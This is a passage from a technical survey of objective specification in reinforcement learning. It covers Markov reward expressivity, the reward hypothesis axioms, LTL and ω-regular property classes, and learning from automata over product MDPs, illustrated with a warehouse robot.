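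A designer could aim for just one of the acceptable policies, for example by giving a reward of 1 for red in A and 1 for blue in B. This works until the blue lamp in B breaks. The robot then gets 1 for red in A, so it ends up with red in both rooms, even though blue in A and red in B would be acceptable and is still possible.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. Given a set of acceptable policies, it computes the expected discounted visit counts of these policies and their neighbours, the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. Once these counts are known, returns are linear in the rewards, so a linear program can require the acceptable policies to have equal returns and each neighbour's return to be lower by at least a margin ε. The program maximizes ε. If the maximum is positive, the algorithm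 outputs the rewards, and otherwise it reports failure. In the lamp example, adding the constraints for red-red and blue-blue gives 2ε ≤ 0, so it reports failure.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the rewards can be any real numbers, but the problem is NP-hard if they must come from a finite set. The algorithm also needs a model of the environment. This matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

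To see how common failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. The counterexamples are therefore not rare, but random sets of policies are a poor guide to the tasks people want done.

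Where a suitable reward exists, computing it can help an agent learn an acceptable policy. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they steered at right angles to the direct route and relied on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them with the computed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

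### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate mostly require the reward to rank all policies as the designer would, including the bad ones. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to favour the better of two imperfect ones. Without this requirement, the problem can become trivial, because any single policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal for a reward that gives 0 for that action and −1 for all others.

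Skalse and Abate study three kinds of task, starting with those that have several objectives. Suppose the warehouse robot serves either a northern or a southern customer each morning, and the designer judges it by whichever customer gets fewer deliveries on average. Over ten mornings, always going north gives the customers 10 and 0 deliveries, and always going south gives them 0 and 10. Tossing a coin each morning gives each customer an average of 5, so the designer prefers the coin. They prove that a Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the designer's ranking of policies matches a weighted sum of those rewards. With weights w₁ and w₂, the three policies score 10w₁, 10w₂ and 5w₁ + 5w₂. The coin's score is always halfway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Except in degenerate cases, their theorem also rules out strict priorities among objectives and limits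 such as "as fast as possible, with expected damage below a threshold".

Scalar rewards also have difficulty expressing attitudes to risk. A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the return. The certain return is then worth √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble half of √11, or about 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of the first one's on every run, unless the first reward gives every run the same return. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which leaves the attitude to risk unchanged.

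Their proof relies on γ being at least 0.5, which lets a sum of selected powers of γ take any value from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), much as any fraction can be written in binary. A run that mixes two transitions in the right pattern can therefore have any return between the two extremes. This creates so many ties between runs that the designer has almost no freedom in choosing the rewards. In a particular environment, however, most of these runs may be impossible. If the environment branches like a tree, for instance, only one path leads to each state, so the designer can reshape the returns freely.

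The last kind of task concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot never has to go back, but it must stay out of places with no way back. On a known floor plan, the designer can list those places and penalise them. If someone then installs a door that locks behind the robot, the list is wrong. For any one transition function there is a Markov reward that ranks policies correctly, but no single reward does so for all transition functions, unless the modal requirement makes no real difference. Skalse and Abate count this as a failure because reinforcement learning is meant for unknown environments. LTL has the same limitation, since a formula can refer only to what happens on a run. G F start would force the robot to keep returning, when the task only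 requires that it be able to.

### How rewards and temporal logic compare

Markov rewards cannot express many objectives, which raises the question of whether another formalism can express everything they can and more. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective and determined, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express the second. They count one formalism as able to express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

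The table covers four of the 17 formalisms. Each entry shows whether the row's formalism can express a ranking that the column's cannot, and why. Markov rewards and reward machines both use discounting here.

| | Markov rewards | Reward machines | Limit-average rewards | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | – | no | yes, early events | yes, several grades |
| Reward machines | yes, history | – | yes, early events | yes, several grades |
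| Limit-average rewards | yes, sudden jumps | yes, sudden jumps | – | yes, several grades |
| LTL | yes, sudden jumps | yes, sudden jumps | yes, early events | – |

Safety objectives show the sudden jumps most clearly. Suppose a robot next to an unsafe cell enters it with probability ε at each step, with no time limit. The probability of satisfying G ¬unsafe is 1 if ε is zero and 0 if ε is positive. Under this objective, ε = 0 is best and all positive values are equally bad. A discounted return can't reproduce this ranking because it varies continuously with ε, so if it is the same for all positive values, it must be the same at zero too. Adding a reward machine doesn't help, because its discounted return is also continuous in ε.

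When nothing is random, an LTL formula can't give more than two grades. If three robots deliver one, two and three parcels an hour, each either satisfies the formula or violates it, so at least two of them tie, whereas a reward per parcel ranks all three. LTL and a discounted reward can distinguish a robot that drives through the forklifts once and then parks forever from one that took the detour, but a limit-average reward can't, because it ignores early events.

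The only inclusion among the four is that reward machines can express everything Markov rewards can. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists average reward and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. Both can express some objectives that Markov rewards can't, but Subramani and colleagues' results show that neither can express everything Markov rewards can.

Some formalisms, such as an arbitrary ranking of policies, cover all four, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise. Their comparison is also limited to stationary policies, so it misses the difficulty of the petrol station task. No stationary policy visits the station exactly once, so all of them fail equally, and a reward of zero everywhere ranks them correctly. Their reward machines always use discounting, so the comparison also omits reward machines with a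 limit average, which solve the petrol problem.

### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers nevertheless hold that rewards are enough. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when this is true. It starts from a designer's preferences over finite histories and over lotteries, which are random choices between histories. One policy counts as better than another if, from some time on, the designer always prefers the lottery it produces.

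John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice supplies four of the conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when both are mixed with the same C in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

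If the designer's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the designer prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The designer can turn u into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history. But this reward may depend on the entire history.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ, which may differ from one transition to another, such that

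u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here t·h is the history h with the transition t put in front of it. (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) give a version with one fixed discount in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*.) It follows that, for any two histories h and k,

u(t·h) − u(t·k) = γ(t)(u(h) − u(k)).

Since γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, an earlier event can weaken or cancel a preference about what comes next, but never reverse it.

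The petrol station example violates this axiom. A car that has not yet refuelled should prefer a future with one visit to a future with none, but after a visit it should prefer the future with none. The lamp example violates it too, because a red lamp in A makes blue better in B, and a blue lamp in A makes red better. In another counterexample, from Abel and colleagues, the designer distinguishes between two policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues' framework excludes this case from the start because the two policies produce identical histories, which seems right, since no designer could observe the difference.

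### What memory repairs

When only the fifth axiom fails, adding memory to the state can help. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't been served. If the state records only requests made at the current step, the reward isn't Markov. Adding an automaton that tracks unserved requests makes it Markov, just as the three-state machine does for the car. For the lamps, it is enough to store the last colour and reward a change.

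Bowling and colleagues apply the same repair to an example about risk. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty on the variance of the total is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy that remembers the first reward can do this, and a reward function that depends on the first reward can make that policy optimal. The repair recovers the best policy but not the designer's full ranking of policies, because variance is a property of the whole distribution of runs and isn't an average of scores for single runs.

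Some tasks need more memory than a finite machine has. To make an agent maximize the expected square root of its return, a designer can add the running total to the state and give the square root as the reward at the end, but on an endless run that total may take infinitely many values. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) studies another case, in which the designer combines objectives with different discounts. If one objective has a discount of 0.5 and another 0.9, the first loses almost half its weight relative to the second at every step, so the right choice in a given state can depend on how much time has passed.

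Memory doesn't help a scalar reward express preferences that violate the first four axioms. The preferences of the designer with two customers violate independence. Always going north and always going south are equally bad for the worse-served customer, so by independence a coin toss between them should be no better, yet the designer prefers it. Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose safety comes first and speed second, and compare a fast safe trip, a slow safe trip and a collision. The fast trip is better than the slow one, but adding any chance of a collision makes it worse, so no mixture of the fast trip and a collision is exactly as good as the slow trip. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that such preferences are irrational. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether to give up the axioms or the objectives, but designers want strict priority for safety often enough that calling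 it irrational doesn't help them much.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity instead. The reward becomes a list of numbers, and the agent compares policies by the first number, using the next only to break ties. For preferences that don't depend on the past, the paper fully characterises these rewards and shows that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single number.

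Modal tasks also survive the repair, because a record of the past doesn't reveal whether there is still a way back.

ω-regular objectives fall on the repairable side. A satisfaction probability is an expected value, so it respects independence and continuity. (Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover all these objectives directly, since no finite history settles whether the robot visits its base infinitely often.) Le and colleagues prove that a reward machine with a limit average can stand in for any ω-regular objective, although no translation into discounted rewards works in general when the transition probabilities are unknown. But for the same reason, replacing the reward with a single ω-regular objective is no help to a designer who wants fairness between customers or strict priority for safety over speed.

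## What behaviours can an ω-regular objective state?

An ω-regular objective can express any task that depends only on the trace and needs only finite memory to judge. These tasks differ in how much of a run we must see to judge them. A robot that must "never enter the unsafe cell" fails as soon as it enters that cell, but no finite part of a run shows whether the robot will "return to base again and again". *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) classifies properties by differences of this kind.

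### Seven classes of property

Manna and Pnueli start by counting some finite sequences as good, because finite sequences are easier to judge than infinite ones. For the unsafe cell, a sequence is good if the robot has not entered the cell. An infinite trace has infinitely many prefixes, or finite opening stretches. A safety property requires all of them to be good, a guarantee property at least one, a recurrence property infinitely many, and a persistence property all but finitely many. Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the obligation properties, and combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the reactivity properties.

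Yang and colleagues also list the finitary properties, which we can always decide after a fixed number of steps. According to *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), these are exactly the properties that formulas can express using X as the only temporal operator.

In the table, p and q stand for conditions on the present step and possibly earlier ones.

| Class | Form | Warehouse task | Can a finite stretch confirm it? | Can a finite stretch refute it? |
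|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | only X, such as p ∧ X p | Stay out of the unsafe cell for the first two steps | yes | yes |
| Safety | G p | Never enter the unsafe cell | no | yes |
| Guarantee | F p | Deliver at least one parcel | yes | no |
| Obligation | G p ∨ F q, or several of these joined by ∧ | Never drop a parcel, or else sound the alarm at some point | only if the alarm sounds | no |
| Recurrence | G F p | Return to base again and again | no | no |
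| Persistence | F G p | Eventually park at the base for good | no | no |
| Reactivity | G F p ∨ F G q, or several of these joined by ∧ | Keep delivering for ever, unless orders stop coming | no | no |

The last two columns assume that any label can follow any other in the trace. Someone who knows the floor plan can sometimes tell sooner whether the trace will meet the objective. For example, the robot can't visit the base again if a door has locked behind it and cut it off from the base.

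The classes overlap. G p holds exactly when there are infinitely many steps at which p has held at every step so far, so every safety property is also a recurrence property. Similar rewritings show that recurrence and persistence each contain both safety and guarantee. The obligation properties are exactly those that belong to both recurrence and persistence. Reactivity contains all the other classes and every ω-regular property. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) restates the corresponding result for formulas, that every LTL formula, however deeply nested its operators, is equivalent to some formula of the reactivity form.

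Of the three control tasks from Yang and colleagues, balancing the pole is a safety property, driving the car up the hill is a guarantee property, and swinging the pendulum up and holding it there is a persistence property. None of these is finitary, and Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy in every environment after a bounded number of samples only if the objective is finitary.

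The recurrence class contains exactly the properties that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise. The formula F G base is outside this class because a Büchi automaton for it must nondeterministically choose the moment from which the robot will stay at the base for good.

### Separating safety from liveness

Leslie Lamport described safety informally as "some bad thing never happens" and liveness as "some good thing eventually happens". Alpern and Schneider (1985) then defined liveness formally in *Defining Liveness*. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix whose continuations all violate it too. It is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. F delivered, G F base and F G base are all liveness properties, although they belong to different classes in the table.

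Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof takes an arbitrary property P and constructs both parts:

- S contains every trace whose prefixes all have a continuation in P.
- L contains every trace in P and every trace outside S.

Every trace in P is in both S and L. A trace in both must be in P, because the other members of L lie outside S. S is a safety property because any trace outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside S, so they are in L too.

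The robot's formula is

G ¬unsafe ∧ G F base ∧ G(request → F delivered).

A prefix has an acceptable continuation exactly if the robot has not yet entered the unsafe cell, since it can still make up for any missed visit or late delivery. S is therefore G ¬unsafe. The rest of the formula can serve as the liveness part, because whatever the robot has done so far, it can satisfy both remaining requirements by shuttling parcels from now on. We have to check that it can satisfy them together, because the conjunction of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. For example, F G base and G F ¬base are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. The L in the proof is larger than the liveness part used here, because it also includes every trace that enters the unsafe cell.

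*Reactive Safety* (2011) notes that a monitor watching a running system can check safety properties, but can never establish from a finite trace that a liveness property has failed. The monitor can report that the robot has driven into the unsafe cell at the step when it happens, but if the robot stops delivering, the monitor can report only that the latest order is still open.

Not every way of splitting a property is this informative. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has more than one state. For example, G ¬unsafe is equivalent to

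(G ¬unsafe ∨ F G base) ∧ (G ¬unsafe ∨ G F ¬base).

No finite trace violates either half on its own, so separate monitors for the two halves would never report anything. The construction with S avoids this because S is the smallest safety property that contains P.

Manna and Pnueli recommend using the classes as a checklist, because designers who list requirements one by one tend to forget some. Their example is a program in which two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time. A program that never lets either process use the resource satisfies that requirement. In the warehouse, a robot that never leaves the base satisfies G ¬unsafe. It also satisfies G F base, since it is at the base infinitely often. Only the third requirement makes the robot leave the base, and only if orders arrive.

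### Writing common requirements

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, writes that LTL can specify reach-avoid tasks, sequences of conditional tasks and periodic tasks. All of these have short formulas, but small differences between formulas change what the robot may do.

**Reaching while avoiding.** The formula ¬unsafe U delivered requires the robot to stay out of the unsafe cell until it delivers. After that, it may enter the cell any number of times. If the robot must never enter the cell, the formula has to be G ¬unsafe ∧ F delivered, which moves the task from the guarantee class to the obligation class.

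**Ordered sequences.** Suppose *a* and *b* are true when the agent is at shelf A and shelf B, respectively. Then F(a ∧ F b) requires a visit to A and a later visit to B, but it also allows a visit to B before the first visit to A. Adding the condition ¬b U a rules out that earlier visit.

**Patrol and eventual stability.** G F a ∧ G F b requires the robot to visit both shelves infinitely often, in any order and at any pace. A designer who wants a visit to B between visits to A might add G(a → X(¬a U b)). But the robot's wheels spin on one move in ten. Sooner or later a spin will keep it at A for an extra step, which violates the formula, so every policy satisfies the objective with probability 0. Replacing the added formula with G(a → (a U (¬a U b))) lets the robot stay at A for a while before going to B. If the robot should settle at its base instead of patrolling, F G base is enough, although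 it allows any delay first.

**Response.** Manna and Pnueli distinguish several strengths of response to a request. The table lists them, adapted to the warehouse. In the fourth row, *on* means the robot is switched on.

| Formula | Requirement | Class |
|---|---|---|
| request → F delivered | If an order comes in at the very first step, a delivery follows | Guarantee |
| F request → F(request ∧ F delivered) | If any orders come in, at least one delivery follows | Obligation |
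| G(request → F delivered) | A delivery follows every order | Recurrence |
| G(request → F G on) | After an order, the robot eventually stays switched on for good | Persistence |
| G F request → G F delivered | If orders never stop, neither do deliveries | Reactivity |

The third formula is a recurrence property because it holds exactly when infinitely many steps have no order left open. The last formula is weaker and lets the robot ignore any finite number of orders. Manna and Pnueli point out that a system can't wait to find out whether requests will go on for ever, so a reasonable implementation has to try to answer all of them. But a policy that ignores the first thousand orders and serves all the rest also satisfies the formula.

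**Fairness.** In temporal logic, fairness means that nothing waits for ever, which is much weaker than giving two customers equal service. Suppose the robot wants to use a crossing that is open only at every other step. Weak fairness requires that the crossing not stay open continuously from some point on without the robot ever using it again:

G F(¬open ∨ crossing).

Weak fairness, F G open → G F crossing, requires the robot to cross infinitely often if the crossing eventually stays open forever. If the crossing keeps opening and closing, a robot that never crosses satisfies this formula. Strong fairness, G F open → G F crossing, requires the robot to cross infinitely often if the crossing is open infinitely often, so the same robot violates it. Neither formula limits how long the robot can wait between crossings.

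**Conditions on actions.** The warehouse traces contain only facts about states, so a formula can't refer to an action directly. The designer can add the robot's last action to the state, which raises the number of states from 60 to about 240. If *north* labels the states that the robot enters after choosing to move north, then G(carrying → X ¬north) forbids that choice while the robot is carrying a parcel.

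The 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998 give some evidence of which classes designers need. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a guide to the temporal logic tool Spot, puts 37 of them in the safety class, 12 in recurrence, 2 in obligation, 2 in reactivity and 1 each in guarantee and persistence, counting each pattern only in its most specific class. All but the persistence and reactivity patterns, 52 of the 55, have a deterministic Büchi automaton. However, the patterns come from software verification, and the count doesn't show how often people use each one, either in verification or for training agents.

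### Every even step

ω-regular objectives can express some tasks that LTL can't. Suppose two robots share a corridor by taking turns, and ours may be inside only at odd steps. With p for "outside the corridor" and steps numbered from 0, p must hold at every even step. An automaton with two live states can check this by alternating between them and requiring p in only one.

The obvious formula, p ∧ G(p → X X p), is too strict because if the robot is outside the corridor at one odd step, the formula requires it to be outside at all later odd steps. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that temporal logic cannot express some properties of sequences that are easy to write as regular expressions. The standard example is the property that p holds at every even step. A trace in which p fails exactly once, at step i, is acceptable if i is odd and unacceptable if i is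 even. But an LTL formula with n uses of X has the same truth value on all of these traces in which i is larger than n, so no LTL formula can distinguish odd i from even i.

Wolper extended the logic to cover every property that a regular expression can define. *Reasoning About Infinite Computation Paths* describes an extension that adds a temporal connective for every nondeterministic finite automaton, and argues that regular sequences of events are a natural way to describe concurrent processes.

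The gap seldom matters in practice, because most requirements concern order and repetition, not whether a step number is odd or even. A designer who needs the corridor rule can add a proposition *even* that switches at every step and write G(even → p). The designer can also supply an automaton directly instead of a formula, since learning algorithms work with the automaton.

### What no ω-regular objective can state

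A finite automaton can't count without limit. Suppose a robot should load some parcels, unload the same number and then stop. If *a* stands for loading and *b* for unloading, the acceptable traces have n a's followed by n b's. Every ω-regular set has a deterministic automaton of some kind, so suppose one with N states recognised these traces. Two of the counts from 0 to N, say 3 and 7, must leave it in the same state after that many a's. So if it accepts three b's after three a's, it also wrongly accepts three b's after seven a's.

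For the same reason, no formula can require one delivery per order if the number of open orders is unbounded. If at most five orders are ever open at once, an automaton with six states can count them.

An ω-regular objective also cannot require a long-run average, such as the robot's mean energy use, to stay below a threshold, because the average depends on totals that can grow for ever. It can limit the total within a fixed window, for instance by allowing at most three idle steps in any ten, but this is a different and often stricter requirement.

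An ω-regular objective also cannot express degrees of success or preferences among the traces that satisfy it, so Kazemi and colleagues add average reward as a second criterion.

An ω-regular objective can't compare possible futures, so it can't express modal tasks such as always being able to return to the start. Branching-time logics can, because their formulas refer to the whole tree of possible futures. For example, AG EF start means that from every situation that can arise, some path leads back to the start. But you can't tell whether such a formula holds by watching a single run.

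### What a deadline costs

LTL has no clock, so a deadline has to count steps. The requirement that a delivery follow every order within k steps is

G(request → (delivered ∨ X delivered ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ delivered)),

where Xᵏ stands for k copies of X. Such formulas get long quickly. Yang and colleagues note that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms, and that researchers have designed more compact languages for finitary tasks.

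The automaton also grows. Without a deadline, it needs two states for the response requirement, one for when an order is open and one for when none is. A deadline of k steps raises this to k + 2: one state for no open order, one for each possible number of steps left, and a trap state for a missed deadline. The automaton only has to track the oldest open order, because one delivery fulfils every open order.

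If the robot makes one move per second and the deadline is an hour, the automaton has 3,602 states. Running it in step with the 60-state warehouse can produce up to 216,120 combined states, compared with 120 when there is no deadline. Counting in minutes reduces the automaton to about 62 states but makes the timing less precise.

An automaton needs far more states for exact timing than for a deadline. If a delivery must take place exactly k steps after each order, the automaton has to track which of the last k steps had an order, so it needs at least 2ᵏ states. That is about a thousand for k = 10 and a million for k = 20.

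A deadline turns the response requirement into a safety property, so a late delivery violates it at a definite step, and a monitor can report the violation.

### Variants of temporal logic

LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, keeps the operators of LTL but applies them to runs that end. An ordinary finite automaton with final states can check these runs, which suits training in episodes. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) says that most work on rewards specified in logic uses LTLf. However, LTLf can't express endless tasks. On a finite trace, G F base and F G base both mean only that the robot is at the base at the last step, so they no longer distinguish returning to the base forever from eventually staying there.

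Discounted temporal logics give less weight to the distant future. In geometric LTL, which Yang and colleagues trace to work by Littman and others in 2017, each temporal operator has a random time limit that follows a geometric distribution. The learner no longer has to get events in the far future right, but this also weakens the requirement, because late accidents hardly count, just as with discounted rewards. If G has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, a robot that first enters the unsafe cell after 500 steps still satisfies G ¬unsafe with probability 0.993.

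Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and real time. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators can have time intervals, so "stay at least 2 metres from any forklift for the first 60 seconds" is a short formula. STL also gives each run a robustness score. For this formula, the score is found by subtracting 2 from the smallest distance in metres during that minute, so a run whose closest approach was 2.5 metres scores 0.5 and one that came within 1.7 metres scores −0.3.

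This score provides the degrees of success that LTL lacks, but it depends on the run's history, which complicates learning. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, report that earlier methods either added past states to the current one, which becomes impractical for long tasks, or handled only part of the logic. They translate the formula into an automaton with clocks and add its locations and clock readings to the state. Their agent mainly maximises the probability of satisfying the specification rather than the expected score, because a policy could earn a high average score from a few excellent runs while often violating the specification.

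In LTL and LTLf, someone has to write code that decides when a proposition such as *delivered* holds, and may have to write more for the next task. Olivieri and colleagues use a first-order extension of LTLf whose formulas can contain the condition directly. In their warehouse example, the robot has to be within a distance r of an object whose ID is H123 and whose weight is below 10. A general-purpose solver for formulas about numbers and other data evaluates the condition, so the designer can state a new task without writing new code.

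Some features of the full logic, such as quantifiers and comparisons between a variable's present and next values, can make formulas undecidable. Olivieri and colleagues therefore use a fragment that adds no decidability problems beyond those of the underlying theory, such as arithmetic. The richer language doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards, so they combine it with a technique that also learns from failed attempts, by treating what the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

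## How does an agent learn from an ω-regular objective?

A translator first turns the formula for the ω-regular objective into an automaton, which software runs in step with the environment. The hard part is the next step, in which a fixed rule converts the automaton's acceptance condition into rewards. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise those rewards.

### From formula to policy

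Suppose a robot in a corridor with three cells has to keep visiting both ends, written G F left ∧ G F right. An automaton for this task needs two states, *right next* and *left next*. It starts in *right next*, switches to *left next* when it reads the label *right*, and switches back when it reads *left*. Only the transition back to *right next* is marked, so the automaton takes a marked transition once per round trip. It accepts exactly the traces that visit both ends infinitely often.

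The product MDP combines the automaton with the environment. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. When the robot takes action a, the environment moves at random as before, and the automaton reads the label of s:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the label of s takes the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

The corridor's product has 3 × 2 = 6 states. In Sadigh and colleagues' traffic example, the product of 320 environment states and a 37-state automaton has 11,840 states. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because the software can update q as the robot moves.

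The product gives the robot the memory it needs in the middle cell, because (middle, *right next*) and (middle, *left next*) are different product states. With a suitable automaton, some policy that looks only at the current product state achieves the highest possible satisfaction probability. Kazemi and colleagues call such policies positional on the product. In the environment itself, they are finite-memory policies whose memory is the automaton's state.

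Many of the experiments use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(x, a) for every product state x and action a. It estimates the return from taking a in x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a move from x to x′ with reward r, the algorithm updates the estimate:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α (r + γ max Q(x′, a′)).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in x′. The robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring.

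Training has to restart from time to time, because a robot that has entered the unsafe cell can't earn any more reward. Sadigh and colleagues reset only the automaton, which suits machines that can't easily return to their starting position. They also use each observed move to improve the estimated transition probabilities of every product state that shares the same environment state, since the environment behaves the same way whatever state the automaton is in.

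After training, the robot needs both the learned policy and the automaton. At each step it looks up the action for (s, q), carries it out, and updates q. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues trained a robot to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger between checks, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. The learned policy is in effect a separate map of the room for each automaton state, with arrows that lead from the baby to the charger on one map and to the adult on another.

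### Accepting end components

An ω-regular objective concerns endless runs, but in a finite MDP every run eventually settles down. An end component is a part of the MDP, made up of some states and some of their actions, in which the agent can stay for ever and reach every state from every other. Hahn and colleagues rely on two facts about end components:

- Under any policy, the run eventually stays within some end component with probability 1.
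- Once inside an end component, the agent has a policy that stays there and takes every one of its actions infinitely often, with probability 1.

An end component of the product is accepting if it contains a marked transition, because the agent can then take that transition infinitely often. A run that settles in a component without marked transitions violates the objective. The highest probability of satisfying the objective therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which reduces an objective about infinite behaviour to a reachability problem.

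In the warehouse with oil above the unsafe cell, the automaton for the task G ¬unsafe ∧ G F base has the states *safe* and *trap*. One accepting end component consists of the product states in which the automaton is in *safe* and the robot is off the oil, together with the actions that can't take the robot onto the oil or into the unsafe cell. The robot can circulate there forever using the top row, passing the base on the way. It starts inside this component, so the maximum probability of satisfying the task is 1. No accepting end component includes the route across the oil, because a slide moves the automaton to *trap*, which it can't leave.

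If the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find the accepting end components by searching the product's graph and then compute the policy most likely to reach one. A learner doesn't start with that graph, so some methods estimate a model first and then search it, but Bozkurt and colleagues point out that storing the model takes a lot of memory. Model-free methods avoid this by using only the rewards to lead the agent to an accepting end component.

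### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Sadigh and colleagues wanted a deterministic automaton, in which every trace has exactly one path. Since no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G base, they used a Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs, each with a "bad" set and a "good" set. The automaton accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the path visits the bad set only finitely often and the good set infinitely often. One pair is enough for F G base, with steps away from the base as the bad set and steps at the base as the good set.

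The rule turns each pair into a reward function, with a penalty for the bad set, a positive reward for the good set and 0 for everything else. The agent trains separately on each function, and the designer then checks which resulting policy satisfies the specification. According to the paper's theorem, if some policy satisfies the task with probability 1, then for at least one pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1 make every reward-maximising policy do the same.

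Hahn and colleagues refuted this with two tiny examples. The first is a 2 × 2 grid. The robot starts in one corner, and the opposite corner is unsafe. The other cell in the starting row has the label g₀, and the other cell in the starting column has the label g₁. In every cell the robot can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The task is to settle in either labelled cell and never enter the unsafe one:

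(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬unsafe.

The solution is to go once and then rest, which succeeds with probability 1. But the Rabin automaton has one pair for each goal, and each reward function recognises only its own. An agent that trains on the reward for g₀ has no reason to rest in the g₁ cell. It goes again, which takes it to the unsafe corner with probability p and back to the start with probability 1 − p. Its probability V of success therefore satisfies

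V = p + (1 − p)² V, so V = 1/(2 − p).

The same calculation for the other pair gives 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5, both values are 2/3, so whichever pair the designer uses, the trained robot fails a third of the time at a task it could always complete. Changing the penalty or the discount doesn't help, because the failures come from committing to one pair in advance.

The second example needs only one pair, and its bad set is empty. The task has the form G ¬unsafe ∧ G F g. A safe action lets the robot take an accepting transition at every other step forever. A risky action leads with probability p to a cell where the robot can take one at every step; otherwise, it leads to the unsafe cell. For p = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the two policies compare as follows.

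| Policy | Mean reward per step | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 1 |
| Risky | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |

The risky policy has the higher mean reward whenever p is above 0.5, and discounting with a factor close to 1 also favours it. The reward lets frequent success make up for a 10% risk of failure. The warehouse designer's forklift penalty allowed the same kind of bad trade-off because its numbers were badly chosen, but this reward was derived from a correct specification.

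The example also shows the gap in Sadigh and colleagues' proof. They take a state in which the reward-maximising policy has got stuck and argue that a policy with satisfaction probability 1 would earn more from that state. But no policy earns any reward once the robot has entered the unsafe cell, and the safe policy has satisfaction probability 1 because it never enters that cell.

### Guessing without seeing the future

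A Büchi automaton has a single set of marked transitions, so there is no pair to choose. But it has to be nondeterministic to cover every ω-regular objective. In the product, the agent then picks both its own move and the automaton's next state.

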